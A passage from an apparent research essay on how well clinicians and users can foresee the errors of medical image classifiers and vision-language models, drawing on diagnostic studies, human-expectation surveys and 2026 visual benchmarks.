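Wrong labels probably don't explain this, although they account for many of the ImageNet pictures that every model gets wrong. Laboratories had confirmed the diagnosis by examining tissue for 245 of the 254 hard photographs whose labels the researchers could trace. Poor image quality explains some of the difficulty. Blur or other quality problems made 18 of the 270 photographs hard for the dermatologists to diagnose, and such photographs were more common in the hard group.

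If the dermatologists could flag exactly the photographs on which their majority diagnosis was wrong, they would catch 70% of the errors that all five networks shared and raise false alarms on 34% of the photographs that all five got right, a d′ of about 0.95. Their own difficulty with a photograph would therefore be a useful warning that the networks might fail on it.

In practice, doctors don't know which of their diagnoses are wrong. They would have to rely on feeling unsure, and the study provides little evidence about that because the researchers excluded the "Other" answers that dermatologists could choose when uncertain. Disagreement with a colleague is easier to observe, but it requires a second opinion on every image.

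The study also left out photographs that only some of the networks got wrong, and those errors are probably harder to foresee from the picture alone.

### Ambiguous images and hidden cues

Once an error is known, specialists' diagnoses can help show whether the image was ambiguous or the model was at fault. *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens* reviews the mistakes of a model that distinguishes a skin cancer from a similar-looking growth on microscope slides. Six specialists had labeled the same slides:

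- On one slide, the model was 96.9% confident of cancer although the recorded diagnosis was the other growth. Three of the six specialists had also chosen cancer.
- On another, the model was 99.7% confident that there was no cancer. All six specialists agreed with it, so the recorded diagnosis was probably wrong.
- On a third, the model was 99.9% confident that there was no cancer, but only one specialist agreed. The reviewers thought this was probably a real mistake by the model. They noted that the tissue had been cut at an angle and that they needed further sections.

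The model's confidence was almost the same on the second and third slides, so an overseer could not have used it to decide which answer to doubt. The specialists' labels did distinguish the two slides. But a specialist who found the third slide easy would have had no reason to expect an error there unless they knew that the model had trouble with tissue cut at an angle.

Pathologists do know that such cuts are hard for people to read. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors* (Bahmad, Mirzabeigi and colleagues, 2026) lists them, along with crushed nerves and inflammation, among the reasons pathologists miss cancer that has spread along nerves. A pathologist who sees any of these has good reason to doubt both their own reading and a model's.

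Knowing the images may also help people predict a classifier's labels. *An interpretable deep learning framework for multiclass bone marrow cytomorphology classification* describes a classifier that labels about 87% of cells correctly. Its errors are mostly between neighboring stages of cell development, where experts also disagree. A specialist who knows the order of the stages could probably guess which wrong label the classifier would give.

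Specialists can still mispredict a model's errors if they assume that it shares their habits. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, radiologists made eight errors in judging how far tumors had grown, seven of them overestimates, probably out of caution. The model overestimated four times and underestimated five. A radiologist who expected it to overestimate would have been wrong about more than half of its errors, though the numbers are very small.

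Medical expertise is least likely to help when a model relies on something specialists ignore. For example, a classifier might learn to associate rulers with skin cancer because doctors often place one beside a suspicious mole. It might then label a harmless mole as cancer if a ruler is in the picture. A dermatologist would see an easy case and expect the model to get it right, but a developer who had noticed the pattern could predict the error without knowing anything about moles. The participants who used AdaVision discovered a similar cue in a classifier that associated kitchen countertops with microwaves.

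Expertise in the images should therefore help people foresee mainly errors on ambiguous images, while expertise in the model should help mainly with errors from hidden cues. The claim about image expertise is based on studies of diagnosis. The claim about model expertise has some experimental support, at least when developers can test their ideas. Specialists may even foresee fewer errors than other doctors, because they find fewer images difficult, although more of their warnings might be right.

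### Whether clinicians know when to trust a model

Studies that ask radiologists, dermatologists or pathologists to predict a model's errors before seeing its output are hard to find. The pneumothorax study by Folke, Yang and colleagues comes closest, but its eight participants predicted the AI's diagnoses only after seeing maps that may have revealed those diagnoses. Whether clinicians can foresee a model's errors remains largely untested.

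Some studies suggest that pathologists checking a model's answers don't always know when it is more reliable than they are. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists using AI read 312 slides that contained cancer and misdiagnosed 35. The model was also wrong on 19 of these, but it was right on the other 16, where the pathologist would have done better to accept its answer.

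The researchers attribute errors to the AI in only six cases, all with low confidence scores and visible complications, such as artifacts, angled cuts or a cancer beneath a normal surface. Pathologists therefore had signs that the model might be wrong, yet they still made mistakes. In four of the cases, they found the cancer when they worked without the AI. Specialists in that part of the body also made mistakes, but less serious ones, so expertise seems to have limited the harm.

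The review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* cites another small study in which pathologists were willing to trust an AI regardless of its accuracy. Neither result shows what participants would have predicted without seeing the AI's answer. Someone might correctly expect a model to perform poorly on a slide, then change their mind when it gives a plausible diagnosis.

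Researchers could test whether radiologists can foresee a model's errors by adding one question to an existing kind of experiment. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then with its supposed results. During the first reading, researchers could ask the radiologists which X-rays the AI will get wrong. The researchers would need a real model, because Bernstein and colleagues made up the AI's 12 errors, and a radiologist can't foresee from an X-ray which results an experimenter will falsify.

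## From 2024: expectations of vision-language models

A classifier that looks for one disease does the same task on every X-ray, so someone who has worked with it has seen the kind of task it will do next. A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. The next question may be unlike any the user has tried, so users have to generalize from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people do this with language models in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). For most pairs of questions picked at random, seeing a model's answer to one did not change how well people expected it to do on the other.

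That research used only text. Researchers seem to have rarely, if ever, asked people to predict a vision-language model's errors on images, so we can only infer whether people would foresee them from how the models fail. In late 2026, even the best models still missed many questions that nearly everyone can answer.

### Open questions instead of a list of labels

To predict whether a vision-language model will make an error, people need to know the question as well as the picture. A model may correctly name the animal in a photograph but be wrong about which way it is looking.

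Label prediction changes more, because there is no fixed list to choose from and someone has to decide whether "a small boat" matches "ship". Researchers often leave that decision to another language model, which compares each answer with a reference answer. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, had three models grade the same answers. Each pair of graders agreed on more than 95% of them, although one grader was stricter by 2.4 percentage points on average.

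A model's answer can also change from one attempt to the next. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture with a panda hidden in zigzag stripes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered "cat" twice and "tiger" once. If a model is right on some attempts and wrong on others, a person can at best predict how often it will be right.

The question answering model of 2017 was an early step in this direction, but it still chose from a fixed list of answers.

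### From one answer to the next

In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, people read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and puzzles designed to be hard for language models. The survey did not name any model.

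Random pairs rarely changed anyone's estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would, and showed people more of those. They collected 18,972 examples in all. People's revisions were regular enough that a program could predict them from the text of the two questions. For instance, someone who sees a model answer college physics questions may expect it to do elementary mathematics, but conclude nothing about Japanese literature.

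This is a sensible way to judge a person, but a model's abilities may follow a different pattern. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. With 100 questions of each kind, a user who correctly decides that the first model can do only arithmetic gives it just the arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. A user who decides that the second model is good at mathematics gives it all 300, and it gets 100 wrong. The second model can do everything the first can, but it makes more mistakes in use because its user can't tell where it will fail.

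The researchers then estimated how real models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but the largest could do worse when mistakes mattered a lot, because people became overconfident about them after seeing a few answers. The estimate relies on a program's predictions of what people would believe, so it does not measure how often real users make this error.

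### Expected difficulty and actual errors

People can also judge a question by how hard it looks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 language models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They gave each question a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people that others would expect to get it wrong.

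Models did worse on questions that people expected to be hard, much as classifiers do on pictures that people find hard. But they also got easy questions wrong. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% right even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Almost the only exception was science, where GPT-4 made very few mistakes on the easier questions.

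Early models' errors were in one sense easier to foresee, because the models failed at addition so often that nobody would have used them for it. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, so a user would reasonably trust them with small sums. But Zhou and colleagues describe a model that fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" and succeeds when the user writes the same sum with a plus sign. A user who judges only by the sum's difficulty has no reason to expect different results.

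Later models were also less likely to avoid a question. An early model might produce something that was not an answer at all, but GPT-4 nearly always gave a plausible answer, right or wrong. People asked to check answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could tell were hard. They reliably caught errors only on easy sums and many of the anagrams, where an answer is simple to verify.

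Both papers cover only text, and only models of GPT-4's generation or earlier. Zhou and colleagues also measured how hard people expected questions to be for other people, but did not ask participants to predict a model's errors.

### What current models get wrong

Su and colleagues collected 2,876 questions about images, such as how many objects a picture contains or what a label says. They kept a question only if three adults, working separately, all answered it correctly within 60 seconds. The study therefore has no human score to compare with the models' scores. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models, answering 65.6% of the questions correctly in at least one of three attempts.

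The table shows seven of the 21 kinds of question. The last column follows from the other two.

| Kind of question | Questions | Solved by GPT-6 Astra in three attempts | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 27.5% | 95 |
| Reading the content of a text | 137 | 45.3% | 75 |
| Recognizing characters | 484 | 53.9% | 223 |
| Reading less common languages | 300 | 58.3% | 125 |
| Reading charts | 475 | 78.7% | 101 |
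| Recognizing shapes | 247 | 89.9% | 25 |
| Recognizing grids | 81 | 92.6% | 6 |

The researchers removed questions that models already answered too well, so these error rates don't reflect everyday use. Some of the questions may also be hard for people. In one published example, the task is to count the rings in a picture that match a given color, and the answer is 106. Three people seem unlikely to all count them correctly in a minute.

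Guo and colleagues instead used 522 tasks about things that a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone stopped running after a bus. Reviewers rejected any task that needed special expertise or that they disagreed on. Twenty people answered in their own words, as the models did.

| | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 93.1% | 53.6% |
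| Images only | 94.1% | 55.6% |
| Video only | 91.9% | 51.1% |

The researchers selected questions based on people's answers rather than models' results, so this gap is less likely than the one in *HumanSightBench* to come from discarding questions that models could answer. Still, they chose this kind of inference because they thought existing tests had neglected it.

Models do far better when they only have to describe a scene. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, collected one-sentence descriptions of 200 images, half of them film frames showing complex social behavior. Recent models, up to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, matched the top-ranked human descriptions in accuracy, and most kinds of error had almost disappeared.

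The results are compatible because a model can omit uncertain details when it describes a scene, but a user can ask about exactly those details. A user who has read several good descriptions might therefore expect too much of the model when asking how many people are in the background. Nobody seems to have tested this, but Vafa and colleagues found this kind of generalization with text.

### Failures that models share

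Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models into eleven causes. Errors of perception, such as misjudging an object's size or the direction it faced, made up 53% of the failures. Another 41% were failures to infer something the picture did not show directly, such as an earlier event or a person's motive. Only 5% were errors in reasoning from facts the model had got right.

On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. If each model failed for its own reasons, people would have to learn about every model separately.

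Part of this agreement probably comes from the tasks. Any model that wrongly says a sofa will fit through a door has most likely misjudged a size. In tasks about whether something is physically possible, errors of size and fit made up 62% of all failures. The shared cause is still useful to know, but it is less surprising than the 80% figure makes it seem.

*HumanSightBench* provides separate evidence that models fail on the same questions. In an earlier round of testing, all eight models failed the same 16% of questions on every attempt. If the models' failures were unrelated, scores like those in the final results would leave only about 0.5% of questions unsolved by every model. For counting questions, the share that no model solved was 62%.

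Models can fail for the same reason but at different rates. Errors of size and fit were also the main cause of failure in tasks about what a person or object can reach. GPT-6 Astra solved 22% of these tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 59%, although GPT-6 Astra did better overall. There were only 27 such tasks, so the exact figures are unreliable, but someone who based their expectations of one model on the other could be badly wrong.

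### Asking the model

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, examined whether 33 models could predict where they would fail. Before testing each model, they described a kind of task to it, showed it two examples, and asked what percentage of such questions it would get right.

On average, the open models, which researchers can download and run themselves, predicted 84% and achieved 72%. Some of the strongest commercial models instead underestimated their performance, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12.

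The models were also poor at ranking their own weaknesses. Given two kinds of task, an open model's predictions identified the one it was worse at only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Choosing the task on which the other open models had lower average accuracy was correct 94% of the time. Both figures give more weight to pairs with a large difference in accuracy, so they are less informative about pairs with similar accuracy.

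Kim and Moon then asked the models how far their accuracy would fall as images became blurred or smaller, or as the number of objects to count increased. For nearly every model, the average drop among other models was closer to its actual drop than its own forecast was. All 27 open models underestimated how much accuracy they would lose with more objects to count, and 22 of them predicted they would do about as well with 21 to 50 objects as with one to three. Most overestimated the drop from blur.

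Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed far more accurate than the other models when there were many objects to count, so the other models' results were misleading for predicting how well these two would count. Results from older or weaker models may therefore be a poor guide to how a strong new model will perform.

Feedback helped the models only somewhat. When the prompt included 15 earlier answers marked right or wrong, the average error in an open model's predictions fell from 22 points to 12. With unmarked answers, it fell only to 19. The models mostly repeated how often they had been right, as people may also have done in the 2017 question-answering experiment.

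The probability that a model assigned to its own answers was more informative than its stated predictions. Averaged over five questions of each kind, this probability gave some indication of where a model was weaker than other models' results would suggest, though the correlation was modest (0.26 for open models, compared with 0.12 for their stated predictions). Users can calculate the average without knowing the correct answers, but they need access to the probabilities, which only two of the six commercial models provided.

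### What people might foresee

None of these results shows how well people would predict the errors. In *Trust in Vision-Language Models*, Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues (2025) note that research on trust in these models rarely involves users. In their own workshop, eight participants compared a model's answers about short videos with the correct ones but did not predict its errors.

The human scores can be used to estimate how many of a model's failures people would predict if they expected it to struggle where they do. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, people were unsure of their answers on 63 of the 522 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra failed about 242 on a typical attempt. A person who expected errors only on those 63 tasks would have predicted at most 26% of the model's failures. On images alone, people gave about 17 wrong answers and the model about 128, so someone who expected it to fail exactly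 where they did would have predicted at most 13%.

How easy people find these tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will succeed on them. Belief projection would lead people to predict success almost every time and be wrong on nearly half the tasks. But both collections consist of questions that people find easy, so there is little variation in difficulty to base predictions on. Difficulty may be a better guide across the wider range of questions that people ask in practice, as it was for classifiers and for the text questions that Zhou and colleagues used.

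People might predict failures better if they learned the causes that models share. Many of these causes are easy to describe, such as having to count many things, judge whether something fits, or tell which of two overlapping objects is nearer. Workers on the simulated assembly line learned errors that they could describe by visible features, and a user can often recognize a question of this kind without studying the picture.

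Even so, knowing the kind of question would not help them much. Suppose someone memorized GPT-6 Astra's score on all 21 kinds of question in *HumanSightBench* and predicted failure wherever it solved fewer than half. They would predict failure on counting, the content of texts and a small group of questions about abstract concepts. They would catch 187 of the 988 failures and wrongly predict failure on 114 other questions. Their predictions would be 68.2% accurate, compared with 65.6% for someone who always predicted success. Most of the failures are on kinds of question that the model usually gets right. To predict those, a person would need to know what makes one question harder for the model than another of the same kind.

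Some rules would also stop working when the model got new tools. Guo and colleagues gave several models software that let them inspect images repeatedly, for example by zooming in. Failures from overlooking an important detail fell from 154 to 110, so a user who had learned to expect them would have expected too many. Failures from misreading depth, where two things overlap in the picture but are not lined up in the scene, fell only from 102 to 101.
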